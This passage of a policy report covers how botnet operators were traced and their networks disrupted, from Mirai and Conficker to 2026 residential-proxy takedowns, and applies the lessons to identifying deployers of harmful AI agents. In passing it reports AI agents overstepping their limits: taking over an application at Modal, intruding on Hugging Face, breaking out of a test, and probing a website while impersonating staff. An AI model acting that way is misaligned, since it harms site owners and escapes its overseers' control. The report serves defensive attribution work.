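The Justice Department announced that Jha, White and Dalton Norman had pleaded guilty on 8 December 2017 to conspiracy for operating Mirai. Krebs's January article had not identified Norman. The department thanked British and French agencies and many companies, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, so the evidence may have included payment records.

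| Date | Step | Days since the attack on Krebs's site began |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2016 | The attack begins | 0 |
| By 28 September 2016 | Telia Sonera has a control server shut down | 8 at most |
| 30 September 2016 | Anna-Senpai publishes Mirai's code | 10 |
| 18 January 2017 | Krebs names Jha and White | 120 |
| 8 December 2017 | Jha, White and Norman plead guilty | 444 |

Publishing the code made attribution harder, because having a copy no longer suggested that someone had written it.

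A later case shows more clearly how legal process can identify an operator, in this case through the payments for one server. Peterson, by then with the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, investigated Rapper Bot, a botnet of about 65,000 hijacked devices. He subpoenaed an Arizona internet provider that hosted one of its control servers and learned that someone had paid for the account through PayPal (Krebs on Security, 2025). PayPal's records gave him a Gmail address, and Google's records showed that its owner constantly searched for news about Rapper Bot. In August 2025, federal agents arrested a 22-year-old man in Oregon who, according to the complaint, admitted building and running the botnet.

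Investigators used similar records against Kimwolf. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that they linked a suspect to the botnet through IP addresses, online accounts, transactions and messages. Krebs had named the man on 28 February 2026, and police in Canada arrested him on 20 May.

Even a correctly identified operator may not have ordered a particular attack. Anna-Senpai rented out parts of Mirai and told Coelho that an angry customer had attacked Krebs's site. According to TechTarget's account of Peterson's talk, the operators attacked the site themselves in retaliation for an article. Rapper Bot's alleged operator erased the botnet's logs about once a week, so investigators could not count all its customers.

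### Residential proxies

A residential proxy service relays customers' traffic through home internet connections, so separating customers from the machines they use is part of its business. Unlike a Mirai device, which needs orders to attack, a device in a proxy network relays whatever customers send. Each customer can use thousands of addresses without hijacking any machines.

Some services recruit these devices by hiding relay software in free apps or having it installed on cheap television boxes before they are sold. Others ask permission. CrowdSec's *Inside a Residential Proxy Botnet* (2026) gives the example of Bright Data, whose software lets app users choose between seeing advertisements, paying, and lending out their spare bandwidth. A network built entirely with informed consent would not be a botnet, but websites would have just as much trouble tracing the network's customers.

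CrowdSec, which sells bot detection, traced traffic from 51,000 home IP addresses to a single bot. The addresses belonged to ordinary broadband providers and changed quickly. Real people were also using them, so a site that blocked them all would have blocked some genuine visitors.

The 911 S5 service combined a botnet with a proxy business. Its operators allegedly infected millions of Windows computers, many of them through "free VPN" programs. The botnet included more than 19 million IP addresses, according to the Justice Department's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* (2024). Authorities arrested the alleged administrator, YunHe Wang, on 24 May 2024, almost two years after the period covered by the indictment ended. Wang had allegedly earned about $99 million from subscribers, according to The Record's *Botnet down and administrator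 arrested in 911 S5 case, FBI says*. His arrest did not by itself identify the subscribers who misused the service, each of whom had to be traced separately.

In January 2026, Google took legal action to remove domains that controlled IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reports that this cut the pool of available devices by millions. In one week that month, Google had seen more than 550 hostile groups using IPIDEA's addresses. A victim that recognised an address as IPIDEA's would still have had hundreds of suspects, plus any customers Google wasn't tracking.

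The FBI, Google and other companies acted against another network, NetNut, on 2 July. Google estimated that it had at least two million devices. Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) notes that its operator was Alarum Technologies, a Nasdaq-listed company. Finding the operator had been the hard part with Mirai. NetNut's operator was publicly known, but its customers could still hide behind other people's home connections.

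Resale makes proxy customers harder to trace. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports with high confidence in *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) that many popular proxy brands were reselling NetNut's network under their own names. In those cases NetNut might know only the reseller, and investigators would need the reseller's records to find the customer. Google also observed proxy companies buying capacity from competitors when they lost their own devices, as happened after the action against IPIDEA.

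The supply of devices was still large on 2 November, when Google announced action against XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes whose connections several proxy services were reselling. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google concluded the manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malicious software itself. Krebs lists mass scraping for AI projects among the common uses of residential proxies, so some of the traffic may come from companies with no criminal purpose.

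### Machines the deployer pays for

A botnet's machines belong to strangers, so finding their owners does not identify the operator. Peterson had to find the one paid server behind Rapper Bot's 65,000 hijacked devices. A company's AI agents usually run on machines that the company pays for, and the cloud host can link each machine to an account. When these agents connect directly, the first address in the victim's log may belong to a machine with a billing record. This was true of nearly all the edits on DseWiki, which came from Azure.

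The billing record is also more likely to be accurate, because an ordinary company has little reason to rent servers under a false name. The host can suspend the company's account without cutting off an innocent household.

Agents can still use somebody else's machines, as OpenAI's did when they took over an application at Modal. An ordinary company can also hide its agents by buying a proxy subscription, as Larkfield does. Without the proxy, the appliance shop could identify the cloud host from the address and ask the host to contact Larkfield.

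## Conficker and GameOver Zeus: takedowns by joint effort

Defenders can disable a botnet without knowing who runs it by cutting the operator's connection to the hijacked machines. One organization can rarely do this alone, because the domain names, servers and machines belong to many companies in many countries. In 2009, an informal group of companies and researchers kept Conficker's operator from sending orders to most of the infected machines, and more than a year later nobody had publicly identified the operator. In 2014, police and companies from more than ten countries took control of GameOver Zeus from its operators over a weekend and named one of them, but did not arrest him.

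### How Conficker chose its domain names

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared on 21 November 2008 and infected Windows computers whose owners had not installed a patch Microsoft had released four weeks earlier.

Older botnets usually looked for orders at a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker used a domain-generation algorithm, a procedure that computes new names every day. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, took the program apart and found that the first version worked like this:

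1. The infected computer reads the date from a well-known website, such as Google or Yahoo.
2. It turns the date into a starting number for a random-number generator. All infected computers start from the same number, so they all produce the same sequence.
3. It uses the sequence to make 250 names of 5 to 11 letters, each ending in .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz.
4. It looks up every name. If one leads to a working server, it asks that server for a file.
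5. It runs the file only if the file carries the operator's digital signature.

The operator could compute the list for any future day, register one name on it and wait for infected computers to connect. Defenders had to block all 250 names on each list, but once they had copied the algorithm, they could also compute the lists in advance. The signature check prevented them from using the names to send infected computers a program that removed the worm.

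A second version appeared on 29 December. It produced a different 250 names a day and used eight endings, including China's .cn.

### Blocking the names

The security company FireEye had tried the same defence against the Srizbi botnet in late 2008. It registered the botnet's domain names for about two weeks, until it could no longer afford to, and the operators then regained control. By January 2009 a small company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 Conficker names a day, at first with its own money. On 28 January it asked for help from ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's domain names.

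*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes a meeting in Atlanta on 3 February between ICANN, the FBI, Microsoft, security researchers and three registries. The registries, which keep the official lists of names under endings such as .com, together ran all five endings used by Conficker's first version. They agreed to block the names that researchers sent them, and ICANN later waived its fees. China's registry soon agreed to block the .cn names.

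The participants became known as the Conficker Working Group. By the time Microsoft announced their work on 12 February, the group had registered every Conficker domain name for the next ten days, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). The study was written for the US Department of Homeland Security and is based on interviews with 15 members of the group.

Some of the generated domain names already had owners. Southwest Airlines owned one of the names for 13 March, and millions of infected computers could have overwhelmed its website. Southwest pointed the name at one of the group's servers instead. In a few cases the group took down a legitimate site by mistake and had to restore it.

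The operator responded with a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread over about 110 endings, most of them belonging to countries. Each computer would try only 500 of the names. If it picked them at random, a single name the defenders missed would let the operator reach 1 percent of the machines in a day. The defence needed nearly every registry in the world, because one that refused to help would leave about 450 names open, assuming an even spread, and an operator who registered all of them would reach about 99 percent of the machines.

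ICANN had less than three weeks to contact the registries. Piscitello reports that some of its contact details were wrong or led to people without the authority to act. Some registries would not block names without a court order, and when the list of names changes every day, even one day's delay can defeat the response. Most registries cooperated anyway. By the Rendon Group's account, the Conficker Working Group blocked all the names for 1 April, and nothing happened that day.

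The group had already missed names from the shorter lists on 10 and 17 March, which let more machines switch to the new version. In all, nearly a million did. The new version could also pass files directly between infected machines without using a domain name, and in early April the operator used this route to install spam software and a fake antivirus program. As of June 2010, this was the operator's last known action.

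### What the sinkholes counted

The group pointed the domain names it registered at six sinkholes, servers that recorded the address of every machine that contacted them for instructions. It stored the records at Georgia Tech, which competing security companies accepted as neutral.

A sinkhole can receive requests from every part of a botnet, but the number of infected machines was still uncertain. Porras and colleagues had recorded 4.7 million addresses for the first version but estimated that fewer than one million machines were active. For the second, they had recorded 6.7 million addresses and estimated fewer than three million active machines. The Rendon Group gives a range of five to thirteen million machines behind about six million addresses a year after the worm appeared. Address counts can overstate the number of machines, as they did with Kimwolf, but can also understate it, because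 a whole office can share one address.

The sinkholes did not help much with finding the operator, who had no need to contact them.

### What the group thought had failed

Nearly every member of the Conficker Working Group whom the Rendon Group interviewed thought the working group had kept the operator from using the botnet for a major attack. It is hard to know how much the working group contributed to this, because the operator does not seem to have tried very hard.

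Members judged the effort to clean infected computers much more harshly, and some called it an "absolute failure". At least five million machines were still infected. Members had contacted internet providers mainly through people they knew, and the group set up a dedicated clean-up team only after the rush to block the domain names.

The Rendon Group also lists the lack of attribution as a key failure in the fight against Conficker. Microsoft had offered $250,000 for information leading to the operator's arrest and conviction, but members hardly discussed the reward and saw finding the operator as a job for the police. The public clues were weak. Conficker's first version shut itself down on computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, which suggested an operator in Eastern Europe who wanted to avoid breaking local law, but anyone could have added that check.

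Police agencies from several countries joined the group's mailing lists. Members complained that the US government took information from them and gave little back. One said more private experts would help investigators if they weren't afraid of being drawn into a court case over how they handled evidence.

The group was also becoming exhausted, as many members were volunteers with other jobs. By late March, at least 300 people were on the main mailing list, and some worried that the operator was reading it. Several members thought a paid staff of two or three might have prevented some of the mistakes.

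### GameOver Zeus and the court orders

GameOver Zeus appeared around September 2011 and stole banking passwords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* estimates that GameOver Zeus infected 500,000 to one million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses.

GameOver Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet, so blocking domain names would not have been enough. Its machines received commands from other infected machines and sent stolen passwords back through them. The operators still had their own servers, but taking one down would not have stopped the machines from communicating.

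Operation Tovar, which targeted GameOver Zeus, combined police raids, court orders and technical work. Caldwell describes the sequence of events in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks for the Gameover Zeus*.

| Date in 2014 | Step | Days since the first seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Ukrainian authorities seize and copy command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk | 0 |
| 19 May | US prosecutors obtain sealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev | 12 |
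| 28 May | US officials obtain civil court orders | 21 |
| 30 May | Police begin seizing servers in seven countries, and the redirection of infected machines follows | 23 |
| 2 June | The Justice Department announces the operation and the charges | 26 |

The court orders let the authorities redirect infected machines to a substitute server and record their addresses. The FBI could pass the addresses to US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, which would share them with similar teams abroad and with companies that could help the machines' owners. The FBI did not read the contents of anyone's computer.

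Timing mattered because the operators could quickly set up new servers elsewhere. They fought back over the weekend, while teams in the United States and The Hague worked day and night to keep control. By Monday the operation had freed more than 300,000 machines.

### Charges without an arrest

The 14-count indictment named Bogachev, a 30-year-old from Anapa, Russia, as an administrator of the botnet. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had also used the name "Lucky12345", which had already appeared in 2012 charges over an earlier version of Zeus.

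Kopytoff (2014) reported that Bogachev was still at large on the day of the announcement. The United States could only ask Russia to act against him.

Disrupting the botnet and identifying who ran it were separate tasks, though the identification helped somewhat with the takedown because the government sought its civil orders against Bogachev and his associates. Redirecting the machines did not require his arrest or Russia's help, but it also did not stop him or anyone else from starting again. In eWeek's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*, Brett Stone-Gross of Dell SecureWorks, a security company that took part, said nothing prevented the group from "recreating the botnet from scratch".

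### Sality in 2026

On 31 August 2026, a joint operation disabled Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that had been running since 2003. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains the security company's part in the operation and compares the method with the one used against GameOver Zeus.

Each machine infected with Sality kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that others could reach directly over the internet. Every 40 minutes it checked whether they were still online, and eventually dropped any that did not answer. Sality treated any computer that answered correctly as a member. CrowdStrike joined the network and replaced the real super peers on machines' lists with sinkholes. It could not contact machines behind firewalls, so it cleared their lists when they next contacted a sinkhole.

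Authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against domains from which the machines could have downloaded new malware. The nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation began working with internet providers and national response teams to warn the machines' owners, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

The operation became public within a day, but it came very late in the botnet's life. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), citing Europol, puts the peak at up to one million machines. About 15,000 remained when CrowdStrike cut them off. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that CrowdStrike places the operators in Russia's Bashkortostan region, but authorities have announced no arrests and named nobody.

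Police now often pursue the machines and the people in the same operation. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports that authorities took down more than 300 servers and obtained arrest warrants for 20 people in a May 2025 operation. Criminal services can still return. Police disrupted StealC, a password-stealing program, in June 2026, but *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that they had to act against it again in November.

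### Conditions for a joint takedown

These operations needed an organization whose requests the other participants would answer. ICANN could approach registries that had never heard of the security researchers, and the FBI could bring in foreign police. Several members of the Conficker group thought the US government should support such groups but not lead them, because leading them would make international cooperation more political.

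Participants also needed to know one another beforehand. One member of the Conficker group estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the people in it would also appear in similar efforts. Relying on existing contacts saved time on checking whom to trust, but it left out useful people who had no friends in the group. US-CERT's staff joined the mailing list only in mid-March, almost four months after the worm appeared.

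Legal authority took different forms. ICANN could waive a fee under its own contracts, whereas redirecting GameOver Zeus machines took a court order.

The participants also had to follow one plan, because a single gap could undo everyone else's work. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver cut all four control channels of another botnet at the same moment. If they had left one open, the operators could have used it to repair the others.

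Finally, somebody had to tell owners that their machines were infected. The Conficker group had no organized way to notify them. The GameOver Zeus orders provided for notification in advance, and Shadowserver now does it routinely. After the June action against StealC, Shadowserver sent defenders a special report drawn from almost 30 million stolen credentials, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *News & Insights* (2026).

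### When the operator is a lawful company

The defenders who fought Conficker did not need the operator's name because they knew where the infected machines would look for orders. The victim of an agent swarm usually cannot intervene in the same way, because it cannot see the connections that carry the agents' instructions. A court would also be unlikely to let anyone seize Larkfield's servers over a badly set retry limit. When the deployer is lawful, therefore, the victim needs to know its name before it can intervene.

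Once the victim knows that Larkfield deployed the agents, most steps of a botnet takedown are unnecessary. Larkfield can switch off its own agents, so nobody has to build a sinkhole or coordinate raids.

Prosecutors sealed the charges against Bogachev, and the Conficker group limited what its members published, because the botnets' operators could have used the information. Such secrecy may even do harm when the deployer of an AI agent is merely careless. A careless deployer is more likely to recognise its own agents if the victim publishes distinctive traces of them, such as the internal server name that Hugging Face found. But the same details would help a criminal deployer hide its involvement, and the victim may not know which kind it faces.

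Having contacts in place beforehand is probably the most useful practice to copy. ICANN's trouble in 2009 with wrong addresses and contacts who had no power to act closely resembles OpenAI's email to a tip-off inbox at Services Australia. ICANN responded by planning a named security contact for every country registry, and AI companies and cloud hosts could do the same. They would have to do it before an incident, because OpenAI's agents were finished with Hugging Face in less than five days, whereas the Atlanta meeting took place 74 days after Conficker appeared.

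A convener would also help a victim with no suspect, by asking several AI companies and hosts at once to check their records. Conficker shows that competitors will share sensitive data through a neutral party, but those competitors were all working against an outsider. A company that searches its logs for a swarm may find that it is responsible and so have a reason to say nothing, which makes goodwill alone less reliable here than it was against Conficker.

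Legal authority matters less for stopping the agents, because a lawful deployer can stop them voluntarily. It still matters when a cloud host refuses to identify the customer who used an address.

The same channel for warning people also works for AI agent traffic, but the list of whom to warn comes from the deployer's logs instead of a sinkhole. OpenAI had presumably never dealt with many of the organizations it notified. Sending the warnings through national response teams, as Shadowserver does, would have made them more likely to reach someone who knew how urgent they were.

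## Abuse reports and shared threat intelligence

A victim can sometimes get a message to the deployer without learning who it is. Nearly every network on the internet publishes an abuse contact, an address for complaints about traffic from its customers. The appliance shop could write to the abuse contact at Larkfield's cloud host, which could pass the complaint on to Larkfield. If that fails, the shop could share what it saw with other companies in case one of them recognises the agents.

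### From the shop's log to Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's agents connect directly from their rented server this time, without the residential proxy. A complaint would then travel like this:

1. The shop's owner takes an address from the server log and looks it up through RDAP, the Registration Data Access Protocol, which gives access to the public registers of internet addresses. The answer names the cloud host and usually includes its abuse contact.
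2. The owner emails that contact with the address, a few lines from the log, the exact times and their time zone, and a description of the harm.
3. The host checks which customer was using the address at those times.
4. The host forwards the complaint to Larkfield and asks for an explanation. It may suspend the server if nobody answers.
5. An engineer at Larkfield corrects the retry limit.

The times in an abuse complaint matter because a cloud host can reassign an address minutes after a customer releases it, so a complaint that gives only a date may match several customers. If customers share one address, the host also needs the port number of each connection, which many web servers do not record by default.

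The shop never learns Larkfield's name in this process. That doesn't matter if Larkfield is merely careless, because the complaint has reached someone who can stop the agents. But forwarding a complaint to a criminal warns them to move to another host.

Whether the host may name its customer depends on the country and on the host's contracts. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally lets a provider give customer records, but not the contents of communications, to a private party. Hosts commonly refuse anyway because they have promised their customers confidentiality. In the European Union, the host needs a legal ground for disclosing records that identify a person, such as the engineer who opened the account, because data-protection law applies to them. The shop can also ask a court to order disclosure, but that is slow.

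With the proxy, the complaints would go to home internet providers instead. If 40,000 page loads came through 5,000 homes, each home would have relayed about eight on average. A provider that received a complaint about eight visits to a dishwasher page would have little reason to investigate.

### How often complaints work

Researchers have tested abuse complaints mostly on hacked websites and misconfigured machines. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) sent reports about websites distributing malware and sent none for a control group. Within a day, 32 percent of the sites that received a detailed report were clean, compared with 13 percent of the control group. After 16 days the figures were 62 and 45 percent. Reports with few details worked about as well as no report.

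In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified the operators of several kinds of vulnerable systems. Detailed messages sent directly to each network's registered contact worked best. They led an additional 11 percent of contacts to fix the problem, but most still took no action.

A small shop should not be at much of a disadvantage when it sends abuse reports. In *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2016) sent reports from senders with different reputations. They found that detailed evidence improved the results, but found no evidence that a better reputation did.

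Stopping an agent should take less work than repairing a hacked website, so a careless deployer might respond faster than these figures suggest. The main delay would probably be at the host, where somebody has to read the complaint. The European address registry checks every year that its members' abuse email addresses work, but a working inbox may still go unread at weekends.

### The machinery of sharing

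An abuse complaint goes to one network, while threat-intelligence sharing sends an indicator, such as a hostname, to many organizations at once. Most of them use it to block an attack. Sharing helps with attribution when a recipient finds the indicator in its own systems, as OpenAI could have done with the name of its internal server.

Much of this sharing happens through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which are membership organizations that usually serve one industry, such as Health-ISAC for health care. When a member reports an attack, the center's staff can remove the member's name before passing the details on. An appliance shop or a volunteer who runs an old wiki is unlikely to belong to an ISAC.

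Members can exchange indicators in a standard format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). A companion standard, TAXII, defines how to send the records over the web, so a member's security software can collect new ones automatically. The table shows the main fields of a STIX indicator that the shop, or more likely a security company working for it, might write about Larkfield's agents.

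| Field | Example | In the STIX standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern to look for | The address 203.0.113.24 | Required |
| Valid from | 12 October 2026, 14:02 UTC | Required |
| Valid until | 12 October 2026, 16:40 UTC | Optional |
| Type | Anomalous activity | Optional |
| Confidence | 85 out of 100 | Optional |
| Created by | A link to a record about the reporting company | Optional |
| Sharing limits | TLP:GREEN | Optional |
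| Description | About 40,000 reloads of one product page | Optional |
| Model vendor | Unknown | No dedicated field |
| Agent session | Unknown | No dedicated field |
| Deployer's contact | Unknown | No dedicated field |

The shop could put anything it learned about the last three into the description, but software cannot search free text reliably. STIX also allows extensions with new fields, which help only if the sender and recipients have adopted the same extension. The shop wouldn't know the vendor or the session at first, so these fields would be most useful to a vendor or host that found a match and wanted to add what it knew.

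STIX has a separate record for an organization, with space for contact details. But attacks are usually attributed to an organization through a "threat actor" record, which the standard intends for people or groups believed to have malicious intent. Using one for Larkfield would label the company as an attacker when its fault was a bad retry limit.

The sharing limits follow the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). RED information is for the named recipients only. AMBER may go to the recipient's organization and its clients, GREEN to the wider community, and CLEAR to anyone. The stricter limits can prevent an indicator from reaching a careless deployer that would have recognised it.

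The Shadowserver Foundation, which counts infected machines through its sinkholes, sends network owners free daily reports about problems on their addresses. An owner must prove that it controls the addresses but doesn't need to belong to an ISAC. A cloud host could receive reports of harmful agents in the same way, but somebody would first have to collect the victims' observations and separate harmful agents from ordinary ones.

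### How well sharing works

A shared indicator often reaches only a small part of the security industry. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators sold by two leading threat-intelligence companies. Even for 22 hostile groups that both companies claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5 to 4.0 percent. When both published the same indicator, the second company did so about a month after the first on average. A victim who searched one company's data for an agent's address could easily find nothing, even if the other company had it.

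Low overlap can mean that each company sees a different part of the same attacks, or that some entries are wrong. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 sources of hostile IP addresses, and some included addresses of popular websites and of services that deliver pages for many unrelated sites. False entries are especially likely for agents on rented servers. If Larkfield gives up its address that evening, a recipient that ignores the "valid until" field may block the next customer to use it.

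Contributing reports takes staff time and may reveal an embarrassing breach, and a member can benefit from others' reports without contributing any. Sharing therefore often depends on a few large contributors. The US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated system fell 93 percent from 2020 to 2022, partly because one federal agency stopped contributing.

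These weaknesses matter less for finding a deployer than for blocking an attack. Blocking every hostile address requires nearly complete data, but one distinctive hostname is enough for attribution if it reaches the right company. However, a month's delay would have been far too long in the Hugging Face case, which the companies solved in eleven days.

### Legal protection for sharing

A company that shares details of an attack may worry that a customer will sue it or that a regulator will treat cooperation with its rivals as a cartel. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces both risks by protecting companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share cyber threat indicators with the government or each other (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

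The Act's long-term authorization expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. Industry groups want the protections to last until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants to add a provision against government pressure on social media companies. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House introduced a funding bill with another temporary extension on 8 December.

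The uncertainty has probably done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. That would be a particular problem for intelligence about AI agents, because many of the useful participants would be new.

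Daniel also said that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but would benefit from an update. They may not cover accidents. The Act defines a threat partly as an unauthorized effort to harm a system's security or availability, which describes the Hugging Face intrusion well. Larkfield made no effort to harm the shop, so a cautious lawyer might advise its host not to rely on the Act.

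Privacy law also limits what companies can share. Before sharing an indicator, a company that relies on the Act must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. In the European Union, an IP address can be personal data. Data-protection law there recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process it, but only as far as necessary. A host could therefore defend sharing one address and a time range much more easily than a customer's full records.

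The US government has also weakened the protection for in-person discussions. The Department of Homeland Security has set up a council called ANCHOR-CI for talks with critical infrastructure operators. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the council's charter omits the liability protections of the council it replaced.

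### Exchange among AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has the most developed arrangement specific to AI. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about safety risks. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

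They share three types of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards; threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate the models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, including detecting threats and planning for incidents. The Forum built legal and technical systems to keep the exchange confidential and within antitrust law.

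This scope fits agent incidents badly. The threats it covers are attacks on AI models, whereas the victim of a swarm needs to report what somebody's model did to its website. A member could probably report as a dangerous capability that its agents had learned to break out of a test. But a log entry from an old German wiki doesn't clearly belong in any of the three categories, even though two members, Microsoft and OpenAI, held the records that could have explained it.

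The results are also hard to assess. The Frontier Model Forum calls its first year "promising" and credits the exchange with concrete security improvements, but gives no figures for the number or speed of reports, or for how often recipients acted on them. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* sets out plans to include non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

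The Forum warns that governments will receive unreliable reports if they set deadlines too short for thorough analysis. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI concluded that even partial information was better than a delay. These positions are compatible if the first message is only an alert.

### A US center for AI threats

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, which would be the first for a technology instead of an industry. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said a draft plan was circulating within the government but there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centers. This would save time because they already have members and procedures, but a site owner outside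 their industries would still have no center to turn to.

In July 2026 the US government also set up a group that brought AI developers together with providers of essential services, such as banks and hospitals. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that members would share software vulnerabilities that AI systems had found. This information can help a hospital keep agents out, but it doesn't identify the organization that deployed the agents that get in.

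In October, President Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force," to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, CISA was still not part of it, and experts warned that its absence could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA had published a guide to voluntary sharing about AI incidents in January 2025, so the task force lacked the agency with the most relevant procedures.

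On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters. Such reports could help identify a deployer if the government compared them with AI companies' records, but victims would learn little if the government only counted the attacks.

### The Paris Call

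On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and called rapid alerts essential (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

The detailed wording is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. The text sets no deadline for an alert and creates no body to receive one. It describes alerts between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. This list omits victims that are neither governments nor AI companies.

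The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, leaving nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

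*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. That criticism is fair for alerts, since a signatory could wait a month to warn a victim without clearly breaking any promise in the text. Some safety researchers support the declaration, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organization.

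An alert system among the signatories might have helped in July, because OpenAI and Hugging Face have signed, as has Microsoft, whose cloud the wiki agents used. It would have been less useful for the Medicare breach, because Australia is not on either list.

### A contact for outside victims

None of these arrangements sets out a way for an outside victim to reach a deployer at any hour.

| Arrangement | Participants | Information shared | Round-the-clock contact for outside victims |
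|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI companies | Model weaknesses, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | None described |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided in February 2026 | Threats to AI security | None; not yet operating in February 2026 |
| US coordination group | AI developers and essential services | Software vulnerabilities | None described |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies, on the Dutch list | Serious incidents, by a method still undecided | None described |

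Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes a hotline that encourages AI agents to report one another. Such reports might reveal an incident early, but the owner of a site under heavy load needs to reach a person who can stop the agents.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime offers a model for such a contact. It requires each member country to have a contact available 24 hours a day, so that investigators abroad can quickly ask for help, such as preserving computer records. An AI company's equivalent would need staff who could search the company's own agents as well as its customers' accounts, and who had the authority to shut down an agent or account. Publishing the contact alongside the agents' signatures would make it easy to find, but only for signed traffic.

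The Frontier Model Forum is probably the best placed convener for victims who have no suspect, because its members already have a confidential channel and rules for using it, but it would miss many deployers. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff during an outside safety evaluation. The company involved, Trajectory Labs, is not one of the Forum's six members and has not signed the Paris Call. The Forum would reach companies like Trajectory Labs or Larkfield only if cloud hosts and model vendors also searched their customers' accounts and forwarded the complaint.

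## Signed requests: the Web Bot Auth protocol

A victim would not need anyone to forward a complaint if the agents' traffic reliably identified their deployer. Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard for this purpose. A deployer signs the web requests its agents send, and the receiving site can check which domain name the requests belong to.

### Why the older methods fail

The user-agent string is easy to copy. Gary Illyes of Google says it takes 30 seconds to imitate Google's crawler this way (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*).

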